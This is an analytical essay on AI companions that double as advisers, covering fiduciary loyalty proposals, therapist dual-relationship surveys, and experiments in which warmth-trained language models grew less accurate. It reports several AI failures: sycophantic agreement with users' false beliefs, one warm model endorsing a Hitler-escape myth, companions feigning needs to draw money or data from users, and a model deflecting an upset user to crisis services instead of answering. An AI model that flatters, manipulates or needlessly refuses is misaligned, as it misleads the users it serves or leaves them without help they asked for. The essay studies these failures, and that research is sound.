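Separation also has a drawback for people with nobody else to ask. Singh and Garofalo accept that for someone with little access to care, a good-enough reply at two in the morning may be one of very few options. They want platforms to build in live connections to crisis lines, community clinics and licensed professionals, so that a companion that declines a question can still direct the user to help. This works well in a crisis, but it helps less with the loan, or with a question about side effects from someone who can't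 pay for the clinic.

### Require loyalty

Advocates of loyalty worry less about how friendly an AI companion is than about whose interests it serves when it gives advice. On this view, an adviser who secretly takes commissions is a danger to clients even without being friendly, while a friendly adviser who is firmly on their side may pose no danger.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes holding conversational assistants to the legal standard for doctors, lawyers and investment advisers. These professionals owe fiduciary duties because the people who consult them can't easily check their work. A patient doesn't know whether he needs an operation, so a surgeon who profited from useless ones could exploit him with little risk of discovery. The duty of loyalty forbids such self-dealing unless the client consents.

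Erickson draws three obligations from the comparison. The assistant would have to act in the user's best interests, which rules out prolonging conversations at the expense of the user's mental health. It would also have to disclose conflicts of interest and avoid sharing, selling or exploiting private information in ways that harm the user. A fiduciary may still make honest mistakes, so a wrong answer about a pill wouldn't by itself breach the duty.

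The rule on conflicts is the most concrete of the three. If a user asks about small-business loans and payday lenders have funded the platform, the assistant should say so, perhaps at the top of its message. Erickson suggests asking whether a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised by its ownership, finances or political incentives. If the conflict is serious enough, the assistant may refuse to answer and explain why. Under this rule, the man with the credit cards would learn about a lender's payment before he reads the recommendation.

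Earlier writers had applied similar ideas to technology companies, including the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who developed the notion of an "information fiduciary". Erickson shares Balkin's concern with the power that digital platforms draw from information, but in his account the duty arises because a company has designed a system that acts like an attentive, competent adviser, and has thereby invited people to rely on it. A companion assistant fits this description better than almost any other product. Manzini and colleagues, citing work by Aguirre and colleagues on "AI loyalty", observe that people may come to expect loyalty from a service that increasingly adapts to them.

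Erickson would place the duty of loyalty on the companies that design and deploy an assistant. To critics who would say that a chatbot is just a tool, Erickson replies that a tool such as a hammer doesn't simulate a relationship or offer guidance on every part of a person's life. Hengesbach and Winters instead want the law to treat chatbots as products, with the same liability as for a stove that injures its owner. The two proposals are compatible because they deal with different faults. A companion that is safe as a product could still be disloyal by steering its user towards the lender that pays its provider.

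It is harder to see how a company can be loyal to users when it already owes loyalty to its owners. Manzini and colleagues note that private companies' duties are often largely limited to fiduciary duties to shareholders. Suppose the man recovers from his divorce and would be better off spending his evenings with other people. A loyal companion would encourage him to go out, but the provider might then lose his subscription. The provider earns most if the relationship never ends. Lawyers and doctors have financial temptations too, but a lawsuit or a course of treatment normally comes to an end.

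Erickson concedes that correcting users, refusing requests and warning about addiction could all reduce engagement and even satisfaction in the short run. He says engagement could remain a goal as long as it came second to the user's interests, and that loyalty could earn a company trust and legitimacy in the longer term. That prediction may be too hopeful, because people can't easily tell a loyal companion from a flattering one and so may give the loyal one little credit.

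His appeal to precedent is stronger. Law firms and medical practices are businesses too, and they could have complained that a duty to clients was impractical or bad for the industry. A law that penalized disloyalty would also change what is good for shareholders, since damages and fines reduce profits. But penalties work only where somebody can detect the breach, and a lender's commission is easier to detect than a small change to a companion's design. For example, people outside the company may never learn that it changed how a companion says goodnight so that users stay another ten minutes.

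Disclosure has a drawback particular to companions, which Earp and colleagues describe as a dilemma. If the provider keeps reminding users that a business arrangement lies behind the friendship, they may feel let down that their friend doesn't really care about them. If the reminders are faint, users may believe that it does care and tell it things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The disclosure that best protects users may therefore also spoil the friendship they came for. A broker can disclose a commission without damaging much, because his client only ever saw him as a broker.

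A loyal assistant would sometimes have to judge what is good for someone who disagrees. Erickson thinks an assistant asked for advice on the best vape should give the information and may warn of the risks, and that it should refuse only egregious requests, such as illegal ones. For requests between those cases, he would have designers consider how severe, likely and immediate the harm is, and whether it affects anyone else. He also accepts that ideas of a person's best interest differ between, say, Germany and Nigeria. Professional fiduciaries face these questions too, but each answers for a limited number of clients in a field with its own customs, while a provider would have to answer for millions of people on every subject they raised.

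### Welcome the expert friend

A nurse in the family or a friend who is an accountant can give advice that fits a person unusually well, because they already know that he hates needles or keeps lending money to his brother. The human professions accept part of this reasoning when they allow that a second role can sometimes help the client.

A companion assistant could give something similar to people who have no such friend. *When AI Feels Human*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, suggests that digital companions could help patients manage chronic conditions on a scale that human services often can't match. If a woman with diabetes stops mentioning her evening walk, a companion she talks to every day might notice and ask about her blood sugar weeks before her next appointment, whereas a separate health tool would have no record of the walks.

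Earp and colleagues are wary of such systems overall but add several points in their favour. A single assistant can handle appointments, help reduce stress and provide company. It doesn't tire or lose patience, and it can serve places with too few human carers. They think that for someone who is isolated or very shy, these benefits could substantially outweigh the oddity of paying for a friend.

Another argument for the expert friend is that an AI may lack the needs that some boundary rules protect clients from, such as an adviser's loneliness, desire or shortage of money. Earp and colleagues assume that present AI systems are not conscious and have no welfare that anyone could promote. If so, a companion can't delay the end of therapy because it looks forward to a client's visits, and it can't want her savings for a café. If boundary rules existed only to protect clients from such needs,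 there would be little reason to apply them to a companion assistant.

The rules have other purposes, though. Expectations can clash without any bad motive, and the imbalance of power may be greater than in therapy, since the man tells the companion everything but knows comparatively little about how it works or where his words go. The adviser's needs also remain a concern because, although the companion has no bills to pay, its provider does, and the provider decides how the companion behaves.

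A system without needs can also imitate them. A companion may say that it felt sad while the user was away, or ask for a favour, and Earp and colleagues point out that users may then feel obliged to give something back. Any money or personal data they give goes to the provider. Earp and colleagues also mention needs that don't depend on feelings. An AI system may need data or computing power to pursue a goal, and could in principle play on a user's affection to get them. For the man in the example, the provider's need for revenue is the more immediate worry.

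A friend who is a doctor is valuable partly because she will say unwelcome things. Manzini and colleagues fear that AI assistants will not, because providers may tune them for engagement and language models tend to repeat a user's preferred answer. They think the assistants' human manner makes this worse by giving the impression that the assistants could have disagreed. In *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps*, De Freitas and Cohen (2025) warn that users may also form attachments as extreme as those between people, and risk dysfunctional dependence and "ambiguous loss", a grief without a clear ending.

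Supporters can reply that these are faults of particular products and that better ones are possible. Earp and colleagues note that people can increasingly run capable models on their own computers, where a provider doesn't need to collect the conversation and can't change the companion overnight. That would remove much of the conflict of interest, but not necessarily the flattery, which a model can learn in training from people who rate agreeable answers highly.

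A defender who accepts all of this wants a friend that is expert, candid and on the user's side, which is close to what Erickson wants. The defender would still disagree with the consumer advocates about what should happen in the meantime. Hengesbach and Winters think companies should prove that such products are safe before releasing them. The defender would answer that waiting harms people who don't have a doctor or an accountant.

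### A minimum standard

Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, do not belong wholly to any of the three groups. They call a relationship with an assistant appropriate if it isn't inappropriate, so they look for minimum conditions and leave people free to decide what they want beyond that. They take four values from the ethics of human relationships:

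| Value | What it means | What it would ask of the man's companion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | The relationship's burdens don't consistently outweigh its benefits | Sound advice about the tablets, and tests of whether users follow bad advice |
| Flourishing | The relationship leaves room for personal growth | Some willingness to disagree with him |
| Autonomy | He makes informed choices without coercion | No design that deliberately makes him emotionally dependent |
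| Care | Those he relies on are attentive to his needs | A provider that limits the harm if it closes the service |

The right-hand column applies their recommendations to the example. Their own illustration of care is a visually impaired person who relies on an assistant to get around a city and therefore doesn't sign up for a public support scheme. If the developer then withdraws the product, this person loses help they depend on. They argue that developers who create such dependence take on duties to these users, and should either acquire the competence to meet their needs or stay out of that line of work.

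This puts them nearest to the loyalty view, but they do not fully adopt it. They say the moral considerations behind the professions' fiduciary framework plausibly extend to companies whose assistants become essential to people's lives, but they do not apply the framework directly to developers. They also see limits to loyalty, because an assistant that served one user single-mindedly could harm others.

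Manzini and colleagues borrow a manner from the therapy professions more than a prohibition. Therapists are friendly but take steps to keep an emotional distance, and Manzini and colleagues think this could serve as a template for assistants. It would suit a general assistant such as the coding tutor, but it suits a product sold as a girlfriend much less well, because the customer is paying for emotional closeness. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that their whole approach has a related problem, since some people turn to an AI because they want something different from a human relationship.

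The four values also don't rule out the expert friend, an assistant that is both confidant and adviser, and the paper cites early evidence that AI companionship benefits some people's mental health. But the standard requires facts about a product that its users can't easily gather, such as how often they follow its bad advice and how dependent they become.

### Four disputes about facts

The three views disagree partly about values, such as how far to protect people from their own choices, but much of the remaining disagreement is about facts.

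One open question is whether closeness harms human advice. The case for separation draws heavily on the therapy and medical codes, which rest largely on professional experience and on cases that went wrong. If doctors treat their friends as well as they treat strangers, those codes give much weaker support for separating the roles in AI companions.

Closeness may not harm an AI's advice as it can a human professional's. A companion has no feelings to cloud its judgement, which supports the case for the expert friend. But training a model to be warm might also make it more agreeable and less accurate, which would make it a worse adviser.

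People also disagree about whose interests companion assistants serve now. A duty of loyalty could correct a lot if providers already profit from steering users or keeping them talking, but it would add cost and change little if subscriptions and competition already lead providers to treat users honestly.

It is uncertain how users fare over months or years with an assistant that is both friend and adviser. They might look after their health and money better than they would alone, but they might also stop asking anyone else for advice.

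## Do close relationships harm human advice?

The argument for keeping companionship and advice separate relies heavily on the human professions, so the quality of their evidence matters. Researchers have surveyed therapists about boundaries since the 1970s. The surveys leave little doubt that sex with a therapist is dangerous for patients, but they show far less about friendship.

The surveys asked therapists what they thought of second relationships with clients, whether they had entered any, and how patients had fared after an affair with a previous therapist. They did not directly test whether such relationships make treatment less effective, which would require comparing outcomes for similar clients who had and had not become friends with their therapists.

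### Sex with a therapist

In 1983 Bouhoutsos and colleagues asked psychologists in California about patients who had been sexually involved with an earlier therapist. About 45% of those who replied had treated at least one such patient, and 11% of the patients had needed hospital treatment. But only 16% of the psychologists returned the survey, and those who had never treated such a patient had less reason to reply, so the 45% figure may be too high.

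Pope and Vetter (1991), in *Prior Therapist-Patient Sexual Involvement Among Patients Seen by Psychologists*, pointed out these weaknesses and ran a national survey to get better figures. They kept the form to one page to get more responses, and 647 of the 1,320 psychologists they wrote to filled it in. Of those, 323 had seen at least one patient who had been sexually involved with a therapist. These psychologists reported 958 such patients and judged that the involvement had harmed 866 of them, or 90%. About 14% of the patients had attempted suicide, and 1% had killed themselves. Only 17% of those harmed had fully recovered.

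The psychologists often saw harm even when the affair began after therapy ended. Among women, they reported harm in 95% of cases that began during therapy and 80% of those that began afterwards. For men, the figures were 80% and 86%. Pope and Vetter could not explain this reversal and thought it might be an accident of the sample. The survey did not record how long after therapy the affair started, so it can't show whether two years or five is a sensible waiting period.

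The 90% figure also doesn't measure the share of all such patients who come to harm. The survey counted only patients who later saw another psychologist, so it missed those who were content and those who never wanted to see a therapist again. The psychologists answered from memory and used their own idea of harm, because the form didn't define it. Nearly a third of the patients had suffered incest or other sexual abuse as children, which made it hard to tell how much of their distress came from the therapist. The psychologists probably missed some harm too, since it can take years to show.

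The case for a ban doesn't depend on the 90% figure, because research that avoids some of these problems also points to harm. Pope (2001), in *Sex Between Therapists and Clients*, describes studies that included patients who never returned to therapy, and others that compared patients with carefully matched groups, such as people who had been in therapy without sexual contact. Some used independent clinicians and standard psychological tests. Pope gives few numbers for these comparisons, but he reports a significantly higher risk of suicide among patients who had sex with a therapist than in other groups of patients.

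The frequency of such affairs is harder to estimate, because most surveys rely on therapists to admit to them. Pope combined eight national surveys covering 5,148 American therapists. About 4.4% reported sex with at least one client (7% of the men and 1.5% of the women), and the reports fell by about 10% a year. Therapists may have behaved better over time, or they may have grown more careful about what they admitted, since a growing number of states were making sex with clients a crime.

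Clemens, Brähler and Fegert (2021), in *#patientstoo*, surveyed a random sample of 2,503 members of the public in Germany. Of these, 2.2% of women and 0.8% of men said they had had sexual contact with a health professional who was treating them. About half of those who were adults at the time said they had consented. Clemens and colleagues don't accept that a patient can consent, given the gap in power. They did not ask how the contact had affected people, so the survey can't show whether those who said they had consented were harmed less.

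A survey of the general public would suit the question of friendship well, because it could find people who had befriended a therapist and were not harmed by it. Ethics committees and any therapists they see later have little reason to hear about these people.

### What therapists think of friendship

Borys and Pope (1989), in *Dual Relationships between Therapist & Client*, ran the first national survey to focus on nonsexual relationships. They wrote to 4,800 American psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers, and 49% replied. They asked half of the therapists how ethical various acts were and the other half how many clients they had done them with, so no one had to call an act unethical and then admit to it.

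| Act | Therapists who called it never ethical | Therapists who had done it with at least one client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex with a current client | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| Selling a client a product | 70.8% | 2.2% |
| Sex with a client after therapy ended | 68.4% | 3.9% |
| Inviting clients to a party or social event | 63.5% | 7.2% |
| Employing a client | 49.9% | 8.0% |
| Going out to eat with a client after a session | 43.2% | 11.6% |
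| Buying goods or services from a client | 36.7% | 21.7% |
| Becoming friends with a client after therapy ended | 14.8% | 30.2% |
| Accepting an invitation to a client's special occasion | 6.3% | 35.1% |

Therapists objected much less to friendship with a former client than to sex or selling. Only 15% ruled it out, though another 38% would accept it only under rare conditions. The survey had no question about friendship with a current client, which would be a closer parallel to a companion assistant. The nearest items are the party invitation and the meal after a session, and therapists disapproved of both much more strongly than of a later friendship.

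These answers measure opinions and conduct. Borys and Pope warn that common beliefs and habits are not the same as ethical standards, and that much was still unknown about the effects of acts that may harm patients.

Therapists' opinions also varied with their training. Psychodynamic therapists, who are trained to pay close attention to the feelings that develop between client and therapist, disapproved of social and financial dealings with clients more than other therapists did. Borys and Pope suggest that this training may make therapists more aware of the dangers, but the therapists may simply have learned a stricter rule. The survey has no data on how clients fared, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

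### Why the surveys can't give a rate of harm

Suppose that 1,000 people make friends with their former therapists and 50 of them are harmed by it. Forty of those 50 go to a new therapist, and so do ten of the 950 who were unharmed. A survey of the new therapists would find harm in 40 of 50 friendships, or 80%, although the true rate was 5%. The figures on sex are distorted in the same way, but researchers there also have matched comparison groups.

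Asking therapists who became friends with their clients would probably underestimate the harm. Aikman (1994), in *Ethics in Psychotherapy*, asked clinicians to rate the quality of friendships with former clients. A therapist may rate a friendship highly without knowing that the former client is depressed again and feels unable to ask a friend for treatment.

Aikman also notes that psychologists disagree on when a client stops being a client and on what separates a close friend from an acquaintance. Two surveys that count friendships could therefore be counting quite different things.

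Complaint records don't solve the problem, because what people complain about can evidently be very different from what troubles psychologists. For *Ethical Dilemmas Encountered by Members of the American Psychological Association*, Pope and Vetter (1992) asked 1,319 of the association's members to describe a recent incident that had troubled them. They received 679 replies describing 703 incidents. Confidentiality was the most common issue, at 18% of incidents, followed by blurred or conflicting relationships, at 17%. Yet in 1990 confidentiality was the main issue in only 2% of the active cases before the association's ethics committee.

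Pope and Vetter's survey asked psychologists for anything "ethically challenging or troubling", which covers more than unethical conduct. Lestina and Walljasper misread it when they cite it as showing that multiple relationships were the second most frequent type of unethical conduct. Some of the psychologists who replied thought their second relationships had helped. One treated couples from his own small church whom he also knew socially, and found it useful to see how they behaved in a group.

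Another respondent was treating a child when he and the child's mother became attracted to each other. He referred the child to someone else to avoid a second role. He may well have been right, but the child lost the progress they had made together. A survey that counts only the harm done by second relationships would leave this case out.

Pope's *Dual relationships in psychotherapy* (1991) called the research on nonsexual relationships "meager". In *To Cross or Not To Cross* (2017), Black was still asking researchers to correct the methodological errors in the older surveys.

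### The slippery slope

Defenders of strict rules can reply that friendship matters mainly because of what it may lead to. Gutheil and Gabbard, in *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993), say that therapist and patient rarely go straight from talking to intercourse. They more often start with first names and personal conversation, then move on to hugs, lunches and dinners.

Even if most affairs begin with small departures from the usual distance, that doesn't mean such departures often lead to affairs. Gutheil and Gabbard themselves say that not every boundary crossing, or even every violation, leads to sexual misconduct or is evidence of it.

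Borys and Pope found that about 35% of therapists had accepted an invitation to a client's special occasion, while 0.5% reported sex with a current client and 3.9% with a former one. Even if every therapist who reported sex with a client had also accepted an invitation, about seven in eight of those who accepted one would have reported no sexual contact.

That doesn't prove the invitations are harmless. Therapists who accept them might still be several times as likely as others to begin an affair, and the published tables don't show whether the same therapists reported both. The survey does give the worry some support. Male therapists took on second professional roles with more of their clients than female therapists did, and there were signs that these clients were mainly women, though the signs were too weak for Borys and Pope to rely on. Sexual exploitation by therapists also mostly involves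 male therapists and female clients.

Black says that newer studies have not found that crossings and violations tend to go together, and that nobody has conclusively shown that a crossing must end in a violation. The lack of proof that violations must follow doesn't settle much, because a crossing could raise the risk of a violation such as an affair without making it inevitable. The failure to find a correlation would matter more, but Black gives no figures for it, and any such study relies on therapists admitting to violations.

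Boundary theory has also done some harm. Gutheil and Gabbard describe a Massachusetts doctor whose licensing board inferred a sexual relationship from an "undisputed level of intimacy" with a patient. The doctor was eventually cleared. In a later article, *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings*, they write that fear of sanctions can make professionals rigid in ways that may harm patients. Black's examples of excessive caution include turning down a child's small holiday present and refusing to extend a session for a client in crisis.

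Talking to a colleague, a common safeguard, may be weaker than the codes assume. Black cites research in which 80% of boundary violators had consulted their peers about their attraction to the client. But this figure leaves out therapists who consulted a colleague and went no further, so consultation may still prevent many affairs.

### Warmth within the professional role

A therapist can be close to a client without taking on a second role. Gutheil and Gabbard say that strict abstinence, in which the therapist satisfies none of the patient's wishes, is neither desirable nor possible. They accept a distinction between needs that must be met for a patient to grow, such as being understood, and demands that a therapist can't meet without doing harm. If a therapist tries to make up for everything the patient's parents failed to give, the patient may take this as a promise that the therapist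 can't keep.

In one example, an analyst agreed to go to his patient's wedding, then changed his mind because he thought his presence would be a distraction. Later the patient's first child died, and the analyst went to the funeral. The patient found both decisions supportive. An adviser following a fixed rule about attending such events would have got one of these decisions wrong.

Another patient threw herself at her therapist's feet, seized his hand and asked whether he understood how awful things had been for her. He told her gently that what was happening was interesting but wasn't therapy, and asked her to go back to her chair. She did, and they talked about it. Gutheil and Gabbard think that discussing a boundary crossing like this often makes it much less harmful.

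The profession's founders were much less careful. Sigmund Freud lent patients books, gave some of them a good deal of money, and analysed his own daughter Anna. He once fed a patient known as the Rat Man, and later analysts debated whether this was ordinary kindness or an implied promise to take charge of other parts of the man's life. Gutheil and Gabbard say that such behaviour is no longer acceptable, even though Freud did it.

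Clinical stories like these are weak evidence of how often closeness helps or hurts, because their authors choose which ones to tell. They do show that the effect depends on what the gesture means to the patient and on whether the patient and clinician can discuss it afterwards. They don't support the idea that a good adviser has to be cold.

### Where overlap is unavoidable

Small towns seem like a good place to study the effects of second relationships, since therapists there can hardly avoid them. Of the 116 incidents involving blurred relationships that Pope and Vetter collected in 1992, 41 came from small towns, rural areas and other remote places. One therapist belonged to a rural spiritual community, and clients often came because they already knew the therapist or wanted someone who understood their beliefs. The therapist said the rule against dual relationships was a useful reminder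 of the dangers but didn't help with the actual circumstances of the practice.

In Borys and Pope's survey, therapists who lived and worked in the same small town considered social and financial dealings with clients more acceptable than other therapists did. They also reported financial dealings with a larger share of their clients, but there was no significant difference in how often the two groups socialised with clients. The small-town therapists probably bought tyres and groceries from clients because nobody else in town sold them, and kept some distance where they had a choice.

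The surveys did not compare the results of therapy in small towns and cities, and such a comparison would be hard to interpret. If such overlap did serious damage, therapy might work less well in small towns. But worse results there could also be due to fewer specialists, longer journeys to appointments, or residents waiting until they are more ill before asking for help. Equal results could hide harm from the overlap if clients gained about as much from having a therapist who knows the community.

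Some clients in these places have no other therapist nearby. Treatment from an acquaintance should be compared with their actual alternatives, which may be a three-hour drive to another therapist or no treatment. It may be much better than either, even if it is a little worse than treatment from a stranger.

Military psychologists face another conflict, which has little to do with friendship. Black explains that they are also commissioned officers and may be unsure whether the client is the soldier or the organisation. One was reprimanded for breaking defence law by following the American Psychological Association's code, while another obeyed defence law and was sanctioned for breaking the code. Both owed conflicting duties to two parties, so keeping a greater emotional distance from the soldiers would not have helped.

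### Doctors and financial advisers

Findings from therapy may not apply to a doctor whose brother asks about his blood pressure, because a tablet works the same way whoever prescribes it. Closeness could still lead the doctor to order a test just to ease her own worry. But medicine has more outside standards than therapy for judging her decisions, such as guidelines on which drug to try first.

Medical school admission lotteries offer a better test of how having a doctor in the family affects health than comparing families with and without one, because doctors' families tend to be richer and better educated to begin with. If a school draws lots among applicants it considers equally qualified, chance decides which families gain a doctor. The winners' and losers' parents should be alike on average at the time of the draw, so a lasting difference in their health would point to the effect of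 having a doctor in the family. Some losers will get in on a later attempt, and researchers will underestimate the effect unless they allow for this.

Even a perfect lottery would measure the effect of everything the new doctor does for her parents, including nagging her father to take his pills and knowing which specialist to ring, while the medical codes are about whether she should treat them herself. Her father could gain a great deal from her help even if she judged his symptoms less clearly than a stranger's. The result could also vary between countries, since a doctor in the family adds less where everyone can easily see a good one. A benefit would support the idea of an expert friend without showing that doctors should treat their own families.

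With money, the main worry is the adviser's motive. Closeness can make a client less likely to check what an adviser recommends. If the adviser is honest and competent, the client saves some time and loses little. If the adviser is selling something, the client's trust makes it easier to overcharge or cheat them. Suppose a church member sells investments to other members. People may buy because they have known him for years, and each new buyer reassures the next, although none of them has looked at the accounts.

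The therapists in Borys and Pope's survey seem to have reasoned similarly. Far more ruled out selling a product to a client than becoming friends with one after therapy, and they objected less to buying from a client than to selling to one. Selling gives the therapist a reason to use what he knows about the client's fears.

### How well each rule is supported

The ban on sex with clients has the best evidence. Surveys of clients' later therapists are biased, but studies with comparison groups also find harm, and the harm can include suicide. Pope and Vetter add that a ban would be reasonable even if most affairs did no damage. Drunk driving is illegal even though most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, because the accidents are terrible and staying sober is a small sacrifice. Similarly, a therapist who has to look elsewhere for a lover gives up little compared with what the client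 could lose.

These surveys give less direct support to rules against selling to clients, borrowing from them or going into business with them, because they did not record how such deals turned out for the client. The argument for these rules is still strong. The adviser clearly gains, the client would find it hard to refuse, and most clients lose very little from a ban because they can buy the product or find a business partner elsewhere. A small town may have only one garage, however, which is a good reason to allow ordinary purchases at the usual price.

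The rules on friendship rest mainly on argument. Affection could plausibly cloud an adviser's judgement and make it harder for a friend to challenge advice or to leave. But the surveys don't show how often this happens, or how often a friendship improves the advice. The comparison with drunk driving is also imperfect, because avoiding friendship can harm clients. The child whose therapist withdrew lost some of the progress made in treatment, and a client in a remote town may lose the only therapist available. Because so little is known about the size of the risk, a case-by-case test is easier to defend than a flat ban.

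## Does friendliness make an AI's advice worse?

The surveys of therapists couldn't isolate the effect of friendship on advice, but AI researchers can come closer to doing so. They can train a copy of a model to sound friendlier, ask both versions the same questions, and count the mistakes each one makes.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to be friendlier. The friendlier copies made more mistakes than the originals, including on medical questions. Other researchers have since questioned whether friendliness caused the extra mistakes, and experiments on flattery suggest that a model's readiness to agree can do harm whatever its tone.

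### Five models and their warmer copies

The five models were GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All of them date from 2024, and their developers have since released much more capable ones.

Ibrahim and colleagues used warmth training, further training that makes a model's replies sound more caring and friendly. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies. The new replies were more informal and empathetic, but the researchers had told GPT-4o not to change the meaning or the facts. They then trained a copy of each model on the rewritten conversations. People who compared the results rated the trained copies as warmer than the originals.

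Both versions of each model then answered questions from four tests:

| Test | What it covers | Questions | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 500 | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 125 | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 points |

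The medical questions were originally exam questions about anonymous patients. The researchers reworded them as requests for help from a patient's relative, so "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues put the average rise in wrong answers at 7.4 percentage points. In their abstract, they mention rises of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four tests. On the medical test, the rise still amounts to about 86 extra wrong answers per thousand questions.

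In one example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a user asked whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm copy invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and said that declassified American documents supported the claim that he escaped.

### Sadness, closeness and mistaken beliefs

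People who confide in a companion tend to include personal details in their questions, so Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the tests with a personal sentence added to each question. The added sentence expressed an emotion, described the user's relationship with the model, or indicated how much depended on the answer.

The warm copies did worst relative to the originals when users said they were sad. Their error rate was then 11.9 points higher, compared with 7.4 points higher when users asked only the question. Anger and happiness did not change this gap significantly, but it narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

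Expressions of closeness did not significantly widen the gap either. Users who expressed closeness were the experiment's nearest equivalent to people who think of the model as a friend, so this result doesn't support the idea that such people get especially bad answers. But the warm copies were still less accurate for these users, by roughly the same margin as for everyone else. A single sentence about feeling close is also a poor substitute for months of conversation, which would give a companion stored memories of the user and a long record of what pleased them.

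The researchers also tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They added a wrong answer to each question, such as suggesting London when asking for the capital of France. Both versions made more mistakes on these questions, but the warm copies' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

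A man who is low after a divorce and wrongly believes he can safely stop his antidepressants would bring both emotion and a false belief to the conversation. None of the four tests included a question quite like his, but the results suggest that a warm model would be more likely than a neutral one to agree with him.

Ibrahim and colleagues caution that their results may not match how real products behave. Companies may use more sophisticated training, and messages that combine a confession, an emotion and a factual question may be fairly rare. But the training conversations in the study covered ordinary subjects such as coding and creative writing, and a companion trained on intimate conversations might do worse.

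### Is warmth the cause?

Any further training can damage a model. It may get worse at answering medical questions simply because the new training was on something else. Comparing an original model with a copy trained to be warm can't show whether a decline came from the warmth or from the further training itself.

Ibrahim and colleagues therefore trained "cold" copies of three of their models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. The cold copies did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, and they consistently made fewer errors than the warm copies. The warm copies' shorter replies explained little of their rise in errors, which still averaged 7 points after the researchers allowed for length.

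In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training conversations caused most of the decline in accuracy. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One copy of each model was trained on ChatGPT's replies rewritten to sound warm, and another on the original replies. If warmth caused the decline, the second copy should have kept its accuracy.

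It often didn't. The medical results, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Model | Medical test | Before training | After neutral training | After warmth training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical-o1 | 43 | 42 | 41 |
| Qwen3 8B | MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| Qwen3 8B | Medical-o1 | 49 | 37 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 |
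| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Medical-o1 | 47 | 37 | 37 |

Neutral training lowered all of these scores, and warmth changed them by at most two further points. On some other tests, the neutral copies did worse than the warm ones. For example, Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 39% to 25% after neutral training but rose slightly, to 41%, after warmth training.

This control has an important advantage over the cold one, because cold replies also differ from ordinary replies. Being direct and concise might improve a model's accuracy enough to hide damage from the training itself. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. The gap between the cold and warm copies could therefore overstate how much harm warmth does compared with an ordinary tone.

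But the cold control is still a problem for Shi and colleagues, who do not discuss it in their main text. If the conversations themselves do the damage, models trained on cold versions of them should also have become worse, unless the cold style happened to offset the damage.

Model size may explain the disagreement. All of Shi and colleagues' trained models have about eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. Ibrahim and colleagues made their cold copies from GPT-4o, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Their smallest model, Llama 8B, was also the only one to score lower on a broad knowledge test after warmth training. Any retraining may harm small models, while larger ones may withstand the retraining but still pick up bad habits from the warm replies.

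The form of the questions may also matter. Shi and colleagues used MedQA as a multiple-choice test, which leaves a model little room to reassure or flatter. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, four of the five warm copies did about as well as the originals on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, even though they made more mistakes in free conversation. But question format can't be the whole explanation, because Medical-o1 asks for written answers and the neutral and warm copies scored about the same on it too.

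A better experiment, which neither study ran, would train large, current models on warm, cold and unaltered versions of the same conversations, then test them all in open conversation with users who hold mistaken beliefs.

### Warmth without retraining

A developer can also make a model warmer by giving it written instructions, known as a system prompt, before the conversation starts. This doesn't change the model itself, so damage from retraining can't explain any loss of accuracy that follows.

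Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of their models to be warm and found similar losses, though these were smaller and less consistent than after training. Shi and colleagues tested a version of the same instructions, which tell the model to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend". Llama 8B's score fell from 55% to 43% on MedQA and from 43% to 22% on Medical-o1. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, lost only two points on MedQA and gained two on Medical-o1.

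The instruction to sound like a close friend all the time made Llama do worse, which is hard to reconcile with the title of Shi and colleagues' paper if the title means that warmth is harmless. But when Shi and colleagues told the models to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, both did slightly better on both medical tests than with a plain, unemotional prompt.

Shi and colleagues then tried to train this kind of judgement into their models. They assembled 4,803 examples and gave each subject its own tone: direct for mathematics and law, firm for correcting a user's mistake, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. For comparison, they trained other copies to answer the same questions warmly, whatever the subject.

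The always-warm and tone-matched versions both lost much less accuracy than the models trained on the public conversations, partly because many of the examples came from the practice sets of the same tests. Without a neutral version, it is hard to say how much the tone contributed. On MedQA, the tone-matched models scored two to four points below the untrained models and slightly below the always-warm ones. Matching the tone helped more with honesty. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points. With matched tones, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20.

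When Shi and colleagues added an emotional sentence to medical questions, even the Llama model that had not been trained to be warm did worse, its score falling from 43% to 29%. It sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering. A model can therefore fail an upset user by being too cautious as well as by flattering them, and making a companion less warm would not by itself fix the excessive caution.

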